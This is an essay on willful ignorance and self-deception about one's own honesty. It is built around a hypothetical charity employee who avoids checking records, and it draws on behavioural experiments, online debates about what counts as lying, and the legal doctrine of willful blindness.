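Suppose that Margaret is 80 per cent sure that she is an honest person. Four times out of five, the records will make her 95 per cent sure, and otherwise they will leave her only 20 per cent sure. Her average confidence after looking is still 80 per cent, so if every point of confidence were worth the same to her, she would have no reason to avoid the records. But she may mind losing her good opinion of herself more than she would enjoy strengthening it. If the value she gets from her confidence is its square root, for example, not looking is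 worth

√0.8 ≈ 0.894

and looking is worth

0.8 × √0.95 + 0.2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.869

so she would give something up to stay ignorant. A person who gets little comfort from being fairly sure and a lot from being nearly certain would have the opposite preference, and might pay to look.

Bénabou and Henkel think people usually have some idea of what they will find. They cite an experiment by Eil and Rao (2011) in which participants took an intelligence test and then received several hints about how they ranked. Those who then believed they were near the top paid to learn their exact rank, while those who believed they were near the bottom had to be paid to hear it. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2019), in *Protecting the Ego*, found a milder kind of avoidance. Participants chose less informative feedback about their rank when it was based on an intelligence test than when it was based on a random number.

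Deliberate ignorance can work as an excuse that protects a person's belief about herself, even though she knows she chose it. Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, built a model that explains why. If Margaret reads the records, sees that the donors were badly misled and says nothing, she learns that she is someone who would do that. If she never reads them, she can keep thinking that she would have written to the donors at once had she known. Her choice not to look is some evidence against her character, but it is weaker evidence than staying silent once she knew.

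A perfectly clear-headed Margaret would think slightly less of herself for not looking, but real people may not. Bénabou and Henkel mention a study in which people deliberately brought about selfish results, hid behind fairly transparent excuses, and felt less responsible for those results. They also describe mental taboos, where a person takes merely considering a question as a bad sign about herself. A religious person may feel that wondering about her religion's tenets shows that her faith is weak. Margaret could feel the same about wondering whether she had slanted the report, and drop the question before she reached the cabinet.

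### Choosing not to know who loses

Most of the experiments on willful ignorance are about generosity. In the best known, from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Option A gave the participant $6 and option B $5. When participants knew the stranger would get $1 from A and $5 from B, 74 per cent gave up a dollar and chose B.

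Other participants knew what they would get from each option, but not which was better for the stranger. There was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, which would make option A, the one that paid the participant $6, best for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56 per cent clicked, and 87 per cent of those who didn't took the $6.

This experiment was small. About 14 of the 32 people who had the chance to click declined, and the comparison group of fully informed participants had only 19 people. But the finding has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it with a procedure that prevented even the experimenters from linking choices to people, and 53 per cent of participants stayed ignorant. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants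 in experiments of this type. On average, 40 per cent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received the information automatically.

Why people don't click is harder to establish. They might be confused, in a hurry, or not curious. Lack of curiosity can't explain all of it, because in *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas*, an earlier working paper by Grossman and van der Weele, many participants who would not look at the stranger's payments before choosing looked at them afterwards. Some even paid to avoid seeing them. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by the researchers behind the meta-analysis, argues that people who seek the information do so partly because they want to benefit their partner. The researchers infer that others avoid it partly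 to escape their own judgement, though they accept that some participants may have failed to click by accident.

Exley and Kessler (2023) measured how much of the avoidance comes from concern for one's image. They used the same game but, for some participants, sent the $6 or $5 to a third person instead. These participants could not be selfish, so they had no selfishness to hide from themselves, but many still didn't click. More participants avoided the information when their own money was at stake, between 62 and 73 per cent across several experiments. By comparing the two situations, Exley and Kessler estimated that image concerns account for only about 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance. The headline figure of 40 per cent therefore greatly overstates how many people are protecting a flattering belief.

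The motive also seems to be weak in many people who have it. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment in which participants could open an envelope that might contain a $10 donation to charity, before deciding whether to take a smaller sum for themselves or give the envelope away. Slightly less than half left it shut when opening it was free. That share fell to about 30 per cent when leaving it shut cost 10 cents, and rose to about 70 per cent when opening it cost 10 cents. In Grossman (2014), avoidance almost disappeared when participants had to actively choose not to learn, instead of just failing to click. So Margaret may find it easy to leave the cabinet closed while nobody mentions it, and much harder to say "no" when the director asks whether she would like to see the records.

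A small expense or inconvenience can also give people an excuse not to look. In a market experiment by Momsen and Ohndorf (2020), people did not avoid learning about the harm their purchases did when the information was free, but some did once it cost two cents. Bénabou and Henkel think the price mostly served as an excuse. Margaret could use the afternoon it would take to go through the records in the same way, particularly if she has already spent an afternoon on her defence.

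People don't avoid information in every setting. In *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (Balafoutas, Sandakov and Zhuravleva, 2021), participants played public officials who took bribes from two competing firms, often at the expense of citizens. The officials could stay ignorant of how their decisions affected the citizens, but almost none of them did.

### Telling the truth without looking

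People in these games avoid information so that they can be selfish, but Levine and Munguia Gomez, in *I'm Just Being Honest*, studied people who avoid it so that they can be honest. Someone about to tell a colleague that his presentation was poor might prefer not to know how much the criticism will hurt him, because if she knew, she would have to choose between hurting him and lying to him.

In one experiment, 150 people chose between $7 and $3 for themselves, without knowing how much a partner would get from each. They could find out before choosing, and when this was an ordinary choice, 62.0 per cent did. Another group chose by reporting whether a random number was odd or even, and the truthful report happened to bring the $7. They could decline to report until they had seen what their partner would get, but only 25.5 per cent did. The rest reported truthfully and took the $7.

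Levine and Munguia Gomez think that most of the effect comes from a real preference for telling the truth, rather than from people using honesty as an excuse. Their evidence comes from a third group, for whom the truthful report brought only $3. In this group, 24.5 per cent reported truthfully and accepted the $3 without looking, while nobody in the ordinary choice had picked the $3 option without looking. With only about 50 people in each group, though, the data cannot rule out some self-interest. The third group also looked less often than people facing the ordinary choice, at 46.9 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance.

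A second experiment removed self-interest by paying each of 180 participants a fixed bonus of 10 cents to advise a partner about how much money was in a jar. Participants could first find out how the partner would be paid, which would tell them whether the truth would help him. Of those who knew that the jar held $3, 52.6 per cent looked, compared with 69.4 per cent of those who had seen five possible jars and didn't know which one was the partner's. Levine and Munguia Gomez attribute the gap to honesty, but part of it may arise because people who don't know what is in the jar have more use for any information they can get.

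Other people seem to approve of this kind of ignorance. In five main experiments and ten supplementary ones, Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2023, *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*) found that observers considered people more ethical, and trusted them more, if they told the truth without first checking how it would affect others. Observers accepted that some lies are kind, but they cared more about preventing the harmful lies a person might tell after checking the consequences. The preference weakened when observers could be certain that checking would not lead to a harmful lie.

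It was reasonable for observers to trust people who had declined to find out whether the truth would be welcome, and that trust gives someone who wants to appear honest a reason to avoid information. Margaret would be wrong to apply this reasoning to the enrolment records, because by not checking them she would be avoiding the truth itself, not just information about how it would be received.

### Evidence of one's own dishonesty

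None of these experiments tests whether people avoid evidence that they have been dishonest. Their participants avoided learning about other people's money, the effects of telling the truth, or their own intelligence.

*Binding lies* (Merzel, Ritov and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments with 116 participants in all. Participants first reported something that only they had seen, and could earn more by exaggerating it. They then made a prediction that would pay better if they based it on what they had really seen. Anyone who had exaggerated had to choose between a prediction that matched the lie and a more profitable one that gave it away. Participants who had lied were willing to lose money rather than admit it, even implicitly. This is evidence that people will pay to keep up a false appearance of honesty. Because the participants already knew what they had seen, the experiments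 leave open whether people would also pay to avoid finding out that the appearance was false.

The economist Daniel Sgroi and his co-authors studied what happens when people do face such evidence. Making participants more aware of their past dishonesty made them more honest in later tasks they did alone, but less honest in competitive ones. If that result is general, Margaret's next report could be more honest once she learns that she slanted the first, but less honest if she sees herself as competing with the colleague who complained.

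To test the avoidance directly, an experimenter could recruit people who had written something that might have misled its readers. The experimenter would offer each writer a free summary of what readers had taken the text to mean, and require half of the writers to publish a correction if it showed that they had been misled. If the calculation about Margaret is right, this half would open the summary less often, and the requirement would make less difference to writers who were sure they had been clear.

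Until somebody runs an experiment like this, we can only argue by analogy that Margaret would avoid the records. The analogy is fairly good, because people do protect flattering beliefs about their generosity and intelligence, and honesty is at least as important to most people's opinion of themselves. But Exley and Kessler's estimate is a reason not to assume that everyone who fails to look is afraid of what she would see.

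### Being wrong about one's own truthfulness

In *Self-Deception about Truthfulness*, the political theorist Matt Sleat (2021) gives a reason to expect honesty to be worse than generosity or intelligence in this respect. He uses "truthfulness" to mean what Williams called accuracy, and he focuses on people who are genuinely committed to forming their beliefs with care but have failed to do so in a particular case without realizing it.

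His example is a man who opposed Britain's departure from the European Union. The man got his information from politicians on his own side, newspapers that agreed with him, and friends who felt as he did, having blocked those who didn't. He never checked any of it. Yet he believes that he listened to experts, weighed the evidence impartially and accepted the conclusion it supported, and he thinks that people who voted to leave didn't care enough about the truth. Sleat supposes for the sake of argument that the man is right about Europe. Even then, he is wrong about how he reached his opinion, so having true opinions doesn't protect someone from this mistake.

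Some mistakes of this kind are by-products of wishful thinking. If wishful thinking leads someone to a false belief, she must also think she reached it properly, or she could not go on believing it. But the man's belief about Europe is true, so Sleat needs another explanation. He suggests that the man's wish to think of himself as truthful biases how he looks at his own conduct. The man notices how many articles he read but not that they all came from one side, though he would recognize the same failing at once in a Leave voter.

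Self-deception usually needs strong feelings. As Sleat points out, it is hard to imagine anyone being self-deceived about which kind of grass is the most durable. But people do have strong feelings about threats to their idea of who they are. Sleat cites experiments in which people who thought of themselves as cultured because they knew history did badly on a history test. They kept their opinion of themselves by questioning the test or deciding that a cultured person need not know history. Margaret could do much the same by deciding that honesty means never writing a false sentence.

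It follows that only someone who values truthfulness can deceive herself about it in this way, because a person who didn't care would have nothing to defend. It also follows that she may take a request to check her facts as an accusation. When the colleague tells Margaret that donors misread the 70 per cent, he is giving her information about a sentence, but she may hear that she is not the honest person she thought she was.

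Sleat argues that Margaret's belief in her own truthfulness also protects many of her other beliefs. If she accepts that she was careless with the truth here, she has to wonder about her other reports, and about everything else she believes because she trusts her own judgement. As long as she is sure she is truthful, she can dismiss those doubts without examining them. She relies on the same judgement to decide whether a doubt deserves attention, so she is unlikely to discover the error by thinking it over. She needs evidence that doesn't depend on her opinion of herself, such as a count of how many trainees enrolled.

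Groups can make this worse. If people belong to a group partly because of what they believe, they have an interest in assuring one another that they reached those beliefs honestly. One way is to say that outsiders don't care about the truth. Sleat thinks this helps explain why appeals to truthfulness tend to inflame political arguments.

One could object that a man who never checks anything is not really committed to truthfulness. Sleat considers this objection but mostly just stipulates that the commitment is real, so it is unclear how anyone could tell someone who values truth but deceives himself from someone who just enjoys thinking that he values it. The man's criticism of Leave voters shows that he understands the standard, but not that he cares about it. His behaviour over time would be better evidence. If he checked his facts on subjects where he had less at stake, we could fairly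 say that he cared about truth and that something had interfered.

Sleat also argues that self-deception is likely, but does not measure how often it happens. People who care about truthfulness must sometimes check their work, or it would be hard to see what their caring consisted of. His account explains why a challenge can lead someone to self-deception, but does not predict when it will lead them to check instead. The wording of the challenge may matter. Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis, suggests that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and so encourages willful ignorance, though she says that researchers still need to test this systematically. If she is right, Margaret should be more likely to go to the cabinet when asked "Could you work out the figure for everyone who enrolled?" than when asked "Were you being honest?"

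### What a refusal tells other people

Suppose the director asks to go through the records with Margaret, and she refuses. He had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that her report seriously misled people, and he must now reconsider.

How much Margaret's refusal should raise the director's suspicion depends on how often people refuse when their reports are misleading and when they aren't. Suppose 100 employees are in her position, and 20 of them wrote seriously misleading reports. If 80 per cent of those 20 refuse scrutiny, and 20 per cent of the other 80 do, then 16 people in each group refuse. Half of those who refuse wrote misleading reports, so the director's suspicion should rise from 20 to 50 per cent. If Margaret had agreed, his suspicion should have fallen to about 6 per cent even before he opened a file, because only 4 of the 68 people who agree wrote misleading reports.

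A refusal is therefore evidence that the report was misleading, but with these numbers it raises the chance only to 50 per cent, so it would be unfair for the director to treat it as a confession. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If 60 per cent of the people with sound reports also refused, a refusal would raise the chance only to 25 per cent.

There is also reason to doubt that the two groups would differ as much as 80 and 20 per cent. In the calculation at the start, Margaret did not know whether her report had misled anyone, and she had the same reason to avoid the records either way. If nobody had any idea how their own records would turn out, people with good and bad reports would refuse equally often, and the director would learn nothing from a refusal. A refusal is most directly a sign of worry, and it is evidence of a bad report only to the extent that people with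 bad reports worry more. A scrupulous employee who frets over every figure could easily refuse even if the report is sound.

People also refuse for reasons other than fear of the result. Going through the records takes time, and if Margaret had to do it for every complaint, she would write fewer reports. The files of a few hundred trainees will contain some wrong dates and missing forms, and a hostile accuser, such as a colleague who wants Margaret's job, could present these as signs of fraud. The records also contain other people's private information, such as why a trainee left the course, and Margaret may have promised not to share it.

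The director can learn more by removing these reasons one at a time. He could give Margaret two days for the work and ask an outsider with no stake in the matter to count the trainees, look at nothing else, and report a single number. Suppose only 5 per cent of people with sound reports would refuse this offer, while 80 per cent of people with unsound reports still would. Then a refusal would raise his suspicion from 20 to 80 per cent. The refusal rate for people with unsound reports is probably too high, since some of them would give in when they ran out of reasons. But as long as people with sound reports have much less cause to refuse the new offer, a second refusal should worry him more than the first.

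Margaret can judge her own reasons better than the director can, because most of them apply only to letting somebody else look. She is allowed to see the trainees' files, and a hostile colleague can't misuse what she reads alone. If she still doesn't want to open the cabinet, the only one of these reasons that still applies is the time it would take.

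## Should sincere but self-deceived speech count as dishonest?

Suppose Margaret leaves the cabinet closed. When someone asks about the donors at the next board meeting, she says her report was perfectly clear. She believes this, but only because she stopped rereading at the footnote and never counted the trainees who enrolled.

Suppose a woman sincerely gives her colleagues a false answer because she has avoided reading the records that would correct it. If they think worse of people only for conscious lies, they won't think worse of her, though they could have thought much worse of her for the same answer if she had read the records first. This gives her a reason not to learn the truth, and a stronger one if her colleagues also detect self-deception less often than lies. Audiences who judge honesty by sincerity already follow much the same rule.

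If Margaret's colleagues instead counted every convenient error as a lie, people would learn very little about her from hearing that she had lied, because almost everyone makes such errors. The claim would still sound like an accusation of deliberate fraud, and anyone who disliked her could use it that way.

Writers on LessWrong and related blogs argued about this dilemma on and off from 2017 to 2023. They often did not separate the questions of what to call a statement like Margaret's, whether to blame her for it, and how far to believe what she says next, though these can have different answers.

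### Is it a lie?

By the usual philosophical standard, Margaret did not lie. The rival definitions discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) commonly require the speaker to believe that what she says is false.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended this narrow meaning in 2019. He says there are three things to describe (deliberate deception, unintentional deception and complete honesty) but only two short labels, "lie" and "not a lie". He puts unintentional deception under "not a lie" because that is how most people speak. He also worries about widening the meaning of "lie", because he is willing to listen when someone suggests that he is biased but gets angry and defends himself when someone calls him a liar. And he expects that people would draw any wider boundary to suit themselves, calling their opponents' errors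 lies and their friends' errors ordinary human failings.

Calling self-deceived speech "dishonest" might also weaken the word. Quillette's *the boy who inflated the concept of wolf* (2019) makes this argument about "gaslighting", which gets its force from the specific and nasty behaviour it used to describe. People who use the term for milder things draw on that force, and eventually the term loses it.

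Zack M. Davis, who writes on LessWrong, agrees that a word covering everything would be useless, but he rejects the argument from anger. If Margaret would be furious to hear that she lied, her colleagues have a reason to keep quiet, but her fury doesn't affect whether she lied. Alexander replied that people choose definitions rather than discover them, much as they design programming languages, and that it is sensible to reject a design that causes a lot of crashes. Alexander seems right about how to choose definitions. Davis's objection still matters once a definition is chosen, because Margaret's feelings should not affect which word her colleagues think applies.

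Davis's better point is that people can define "lying" too narrowly as well as too broadly. Because everyone knows that lying is very bad, liars have a reason to call their lies something milder. He quotes Ruby Bloom, whose former colleagues told clients that a product already had features it lacked, and that other clients were using them successfully. When Bloom objected, they replied that nobody wants to be the first customer, so you have to say that. Bloom suspected that they didn't think they were lying. Yet they knew the features didn't exist, so their statements were lies even if lying only means saying what you know to be false.

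The narrow sense is hard to stick to consistently. In 2014 Alexander himself had called it a lie when a politician claimed that his opponent voted with President Obama's economic policies 97 per cent of the time. The figure was real but covered all votes, not just economic ones. Margaret's 70 per cent is a similar case. Davis asks how Alexander could have known whether the politician, or someone on his staff, misread the statistic on purpose.

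Davis also suspects that most of what people call lies involves no conscious intent to deceive, so the standard definition would describe them poorly. One reader replied that plain lies obviously exist, and compared four things a person might say when she is late. She might invent a meeting with another manager. She might promise to arrive in ten minutes without thinking, though she would have said twenty if asked privately with nothing at stake. She might say ten and stand by it in private, but notice some wishful thinking if she reviewed her reasoning. Or she might estimate carefully and be unlucky. The reader counted only the first two as lies.

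This standard is useful because it doesn't depend on what the speaker was thinking at the time. Margaret would tell a trusted friend that her report was clear, so by this standard she has not lied.

*On Lies and Liars* defines a lie much more broadly, as any communication that predictably leaves people more wrong, even unintentionally. Everyone lies by this definition, which is what Alexander feared the word would come to mean. To distinguish particular people, the essay needs the separate term "liar", which it reserves for those who mislead others in a predictable pattern.

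It seems best to keep "lie" for statements the speaker would disown in private, and to call Margaret's answer misleading. But she failed at what Williams called accuracy and had a motive not to look, so her colleagues can reasonably say she was not honest about the report without accusing her of lying.

### Judging what people do

In 2017 Nate Soares, a researcher in the same circle, published a post asking people to stop questioning one another's intentions. He called the ability to expect good intentions by default "an extremely valuable public good". He thought that almost everyone in small, trusting communities is trying to do good as they see it, though he did not claim that good intentions lead to good results. He argued that losing faith in someone's judgement is very different from losing faith in their aims, and that people who attack aims do damage even when they are right.

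Ben Hoffman, in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017), replied that many cases fall between malice and honest error. He describes a company that tests different versions of its marketing, keeps whichever attracts the most customers, and never asks why it works. Nobody there needs to have decided to mislead anyone, but the procedure doesn't favour true statements over false ones, so false ones will get through. Margaret would be doing the same if she kept whichever wording brought in the most donations.

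Hoffman had been criticizing charities for this kind of distortion, and people at some of them assured him that they had never met in secret and decided to lie. He considered this beside the point, since anyone could see the slant in what they published. In the comments, a reader objected that deliberate deception is extremely common, as with unfaithful partners or insurance salesmen, and that people need words that mean exactly that. Hoffman partly conceded, saying he regretted having accepted a single scale from good faith to bad and preferred to talk about different kinds and degrees.

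On LessWrong, a commenter on *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* pointed out that accusations of bad faith are attractive because people can make them on very little evidence. The commenter asked whether Hoffman had met the standard of evidence he demanded of others, and he admitted he hadn't.

Davis later suggested the term "algorithmic intent" for behaviour that falls between malice and error. A person has it when her behaviour keeps producing some result, so that other people predict her better by assuming she is aiming at it, whatever she is thinking. One of his examples is a father who wants to talk calmly with his teenage son but keeps losing his temper. He loses it when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants, and anger tends to make people give way. If he lost it at random, it would just be a failure of self-control.

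A reader complained that this makes intent far too broad, since by the same logic pale people would "intend" to absorb more vitamin D from the sun. One possible answer is to look at whether the behaviour changes when circumstances do. Someone who starts taking vitamin D tablets stays just as pale, but Margaret might well word her reports differently if she knew somebody else was counting the trainees.

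By 2023 Soares was also putting less weight on conscious intent. *Enemies vs Malefactors* (Soares, 2023) discusses people who do serious harm to a community that trusted them, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Soares doubts that most such people are plotting, even in their own minds. He thinks they tell themselves that what they are doing is fine, and drift towards whatever the community can give them. So he recommends paying attention to patterns of harm, and proposes the old word "malefactor" for someone with such a pattern, whatever their intentions.

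Soares says that people who bend the truth mostly aren't lying, which is compatible with Alexander's narrow use of "lie". He says others should guard against these people more carefully instead of pretending that they lied, but admits that he doesn't know how to do this without hurting innocent people.

Intentions can still matter when deciding how to respond. A commenter on *Enemies vs Malefactors* raced bicycles with a man who accepted a drink from a rider on another team and threw the bottle into a ditch. The team nearly expelled him, but the person in charge talked to him first and found that he had not understood how badly he was breaking the sport's customs. He seemed truly sorry and behaved much better afterwards. The team also learned that it had taught newcomers too little.

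### Does she resist correction?

Judging conduct requires a way to tell motivated errors from ordinary ones, and Davis offers one in another comment on *Enemies vs Malefactors*. A mistake was probably honest if it doesn't recur after someone corrects it, but probably wasn't an accident if it continues and keeps having the same effect on events. Elsewhere he gives the example of wrongly saying that 57 is prime. When somebody points out that it is 3 times 19, he will say "oops", because he has no stake in the answer.

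We can apply this test without knowing what Margaret was thinking. Her colleague has told her that donors misread the 70 per cent figure. If her next report gives the figure for everyone who enrolled, the first one was probably a slip, or at least a habit she was willing to give up. If it uses the old method with a longer footnote, that suggests the first one was more than a slip.

However, people also resist correction when they are right, or when they honestly see things differently. Raemon, a LessWrong writer who spent months in this argument and summarized it in *Partial summary of debate with Benquo and Jessicata* (2019), thought that his opponents overlooked this. ("Benquo" is Hoffman, and "Jessicata" is Jessica Taylor, whose wide use of "lying" had prompted Alexander's essay.) Someone who has thought about a subject for years finds some things obvious that other people can't see at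 all, and to them her refusal to change her mind looks like motivated reasoning. Raemon's example is the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose figures alarmed Taylor. He came to share some of her concern after a couple of years, but even then it did not seem obvious to him. An observer who had applied Davis's test after one year could have mistaken his slowness for bad faith.

Raemon faced the same temptation. He told Hoffman he thought there was a substantial chance that Hoffman's own motives were political and that Hoffman was in denial about it, and acknowledged that this must be infuriating to hear if it wasn't true. Hoffman could hardly have disproved it, and arguing back would have looked like more denial.

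Raemon gave people the benefit of the doubt when they could explain their view on request, it made sense, and they had earned trust through some sacrifice. Margaret's colleagues could also compare how she responds to two equally well-supported corrections, one showing that she oversold a programme and the other that she undersold one. A person with an unusual but sincere view of how to count trainees should accept both or resist both. If Margaret gladly accepts the correction that helps her and disputes the other, her views on counting don't easily explain the difference.

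Accepting each correction is not enough either. In the same comments, someone recalls a colleague who kept hurting people while trying to help them think more clearly. He fixed each fault that others pointed out, then harmed people in a new way. Margaret could likewise correct every figure that anyone questioned and keep slanting the rest.

A better check is whether the errors mostly favour the speaker. *On Lies and Liars* describes a person who set his own deadlines, missed five in a row, and promised each time that he would definitely meet the next. Someone with an even chance of meeting each deadline would miss five in a row only once in 32 times. People are often honestly too optimistic about deadlines, but after four misses he had good reason to be less sure. Similarly, suppose the board finds ten errors in Margaret's past reports, and nine of them flatter her programmes. If honest slips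 were equally likely to flatter or not, nine or more out of ten would flatter only about 1 per cent of the time. The board would need to look for both kinds of error, though, because if it relied on complaints, it might hear only about the flattering ones.

Even a clear bias in Margaret's figures would not show that she knew about it. She would produce the same pattern if she checked the disappointing ones twice and the pleasing ones once.

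### Should anyone blame her?

Taylor thought it dangerous to blame only conscious deception. In her view, this favors people who conveniently forget things and avoid examining their motives, because they can deceive others without consequences. She imagined a seller of a useless medicine telling a judge that he had enough information to know it didn't work but wasn't conscious of this during the sale, a defense no serious court would accept.

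A commenter replied that people can blame conscious deception more without excusing the unconscious kind, and gave four reasons for blaming it more. A deliberate liar can put more thought into keeping up the lie and so do more harm. She has also decided that lying is acceptable in her situation, while a self-deceiver might stop if someone privately pointed out the deception. Deliberate lies may be harder to detect, which is a standard economic argument for punishing them more. Finally, anyone who punishes unconscious deception will also punish people who made innocent mistakes, and make enemies of them.

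Taylor agreed about the extra harm but disputed most of the rest. She thought that self-deceivers usually carry on after one conversation, and that conscious liars are easier to catch because they get nervous. Research on lie detection offers little support for the second claim, since strangers judging by manner barely do better than chance. Neither of them had evidence about whether self-deceivers stop when somebody tells them.

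One good reason to blame Margaret at least a little is that motivated errors, unlike simple mistakes, respond to incentives, as Davis points out. If she stopped at the footnote because stopping was comfortable, the discomfort of being blamed might get her to read on. But a heavy penalty would also give her more reason not to look. Taylor saw this problem too, observing that courts punish people disproportionately because they assume most offenders escape, and that this makes everyone defensive. A group that mainly wants to find out what happened needs a way to discuss deceptive patterns without ruining the people caught up in them.

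Raemon doubted that people could do this with words like "lie" and "fraud". He thought communities need a few rules that everybody enforces, including one against lying. People accused of breaking such a rule feel obliged to defend themselves, which they wouldn't if they were merely criticized, and accusers who exaggerate should lose credibility. He therefore objected to publicly debating whether someone lied while insisting that this isn't an attack on them.

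The fairest complaint against Margaret is probably that she didn't walk down the corridor after her colleague spoke to her. She could control that, whereas she cannot simply decide what to believe about her report. Her colleagues can blame her for not going without claiming to know what she was thinking, and she can correct the omission in an afternoon.

### What courts do when someone avoids knowing

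American courts have had to decide when avoiding knowledge should be treated the same as having it. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a law against encouraging others to infringe a patent as applying only to people who know that the acts they encourage are infringement.

The law firm Foley & Lardner reports in *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringement* that Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked an American patent attorney for an opinion on whether it had the right to sell its fryer, but didn't mention that it had copied SEB's.

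The Court ruled against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. It held that "willful blindness" can count as knowledge, and the Supreme Court set out two requirements for it:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

These requirements make willful blindness worse than recklessness (knowingly running an unjustified risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk one should have noticed). The Court rejected a lower court's looser standard of "deliberate indifference" (Rantanen, 2011). On the day of the decision, Rantanen thought the ruling might have profound implications well beyond patent law.

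The main argument for the doctrine of willful blindness is that someone who deliberately avoids proof of what she already thinks is very likely true is about as blameworthy as someone who has the proof. Without the doctrine, a company could escape liability just by withholding facts from its own lawyer. The Supreme Court also relied on the doctrine's long history and wide acceptance, and it had endorsed a similar idea more than a century earlier.

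Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a law by analogy. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, questioning whether a defence lawyer who avoids finding out that his client is lying in the witness box is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie. People can have decent reasons for not wanting to know something, like the participants who told the truth without first finding out whom it would hurt.

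Margaret would probably not meet this test. She thought there was a 20 per cent chance that her report had seriously misled the donors, which is not a high probability, and leaving a cabinet closed is barely an action. Her case would be different if she thought the chance was 80 per cent and asked an accountant to confirm the 70 per cent figure without mentioning that it left out everyone who had dropped out of the course. If she then told the board that an outsider had checked her work, she would be doing much the same thing as Pentalpha.

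The test therefore works well for catching people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it, but it misses those who deceive themselves so thoroughly that they never think the truth is likely. Other laws are stricter. The federal False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money, applies to people who show reckless disregard for the truth, and New York's Martin Act lets the state pursue most securities fraud without proving intent. Stricter standards make most sense where others rely on the speaker to have checked, as donors rely on someone who writes reports for a charity.

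### What each rule would encourage

The rules differ less in what they say about Margaret today than in what they would teach her to do next time.

| What colleagues count as dishonest | What they would conclude about Margaret | What the rule would encourage her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only statements she knows to be false | She is honest. | Leave records closed and avoid putting doubts in writing |
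| Every misleading statement with a motive behind it | She has been a liar since the first report. | Deny everything, and look for motives in her accuser |
| Slanted errors that survive correction | It is too early to say. | Correct mistakes early, but perhaps also give in to critics who are wrong |
| Avoiding proof of what she thinks very likely | She is honest, unless she privately expects the worst. | Check when she has strong suspicions, or stop herself from having any |

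Judging people by whether their errors slant one way and whether they correct them gives Margaret the best reason to open the cabinet, because a first mistake does her little harm if she fixes it. But her colleagues would have to remember her earlier reports and sometimes admit that she was right and they were wrong. A charity with high staff turnover may not manage that. The willful blindness test relies less on colleagues' memories, and it would work well as an addition where someone plainly arranged not to find out.

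### How far should the board believe her next time?

The board has to decide how to treat Margaret's next report, even if it never settles whether to call the last one dishonest. Her sincerity helps the board less than it seems to. If she had lied about the 70 per cent, she would know the truth and might tell it if the board asked her privately and promised not to punish her. But if she has fooled herself, she believes what she reported and will give the same answer however the board asks.

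On the other hand, a deliberate liar may say something false whenever it benefits them, while Margaret's errors should be confined to subjects where she wants to believe something. *On Lies and Liars* recommends this kind of precision, using "liar" to mean someone who will make your beliefs about a particular subject less accurate if you listen to her. The board could ask for the enrolment figures when Margaret writes about her own programmes, and go on trusting her about other people's and about anything else she wouldn't mind getting wrong.

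The board may also find that Margaret is no worse than anyone else. Hoffman (2019), in *Alarm fatigue vs systematic critique*, argues that publicly accusing someone of lying works well against a rare offender but badly against a habit everyone shares, because people soon tire of the accusations and go on trusting other sources that are just as unreliable. If the whole staff leaves dropouts out of its figures, the board should be warier of every report staff write about their own programmes. Singling out Margaret would lead it to trust her colleagues too much.

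## When does caring about reputation keep people honest, and what stops it backfiring?

Margaret's wish to be thought honest has given her reasons to slant a figure and to leave a cabinet closed, but it has probably also stopped her from doing worse. She has never invented a trainee, perhaps partly because she would hate her colleagues to find out.

The philosopher Christian Miller defends this kinder view of reputation in *Are we in an honesty crisis?* (2026), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. He describes an experiment in which people earned 50 cents for each correct answer on a test of 20 problems. When the researchers marked the tests, the average score was 7. When people marked their own tests and reported the result, it was 14. Many of them must have cheated, but almost nobody claimed all 20. Miller thinks they held back because they wanted to see themselves as honest and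 wanted other people to see them that way too. The experiment can't show which motive mattered more.

### What changes when other people are watching

Most of what psychologists know about honesty comes from studies of people who are alone in a laboratory and whose lies nobody can detect, according to *The science of honesty*, a large review by Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025). Many people still refuse to lie, in one case even when lying would have earned them as much as €150, so fear for their reputation can't be the only thing keeping them honest. The review's conclusions about situations involving other people are more tentative, because researchers have studied these much less.

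Being watched does not seem to be enough to keep people honest. In *When and why does observability increase honesty?*, Nieper, Beersma and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die 30 times in private and paid them a cent for every point they reported. Some did this alone, some reported to an observer, and some reported to an observer who would then write a note about them to their partner in the next part of the experiment. Honest reports should average 3.5 points per roll.

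| Who would learn of the reports | Average report | Average overclaim across 30 rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody but the experimenters | 3.93 | 13 cents |
| An observer | 4.02 | 16 cents |
| An observer who would write to the next partner | 3.81 | 9 cents |

The note made people more honest, but only by a few cents, and the observer alone made no clear difference. In a second experiment, notes had no effect when the recipient had no power over the roller's earnings. People therefore seem to respond more to the consequences of a bad reputation than to being seen.

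The observers never saw the die, however, so they could judge a roller only by whether his numbers looked plausible. One wrote that a player seemed to get high numbers more often than he should. A roller could therefore get a good note by lying more modestly, which is still an improvement because smaller lies do less harm.

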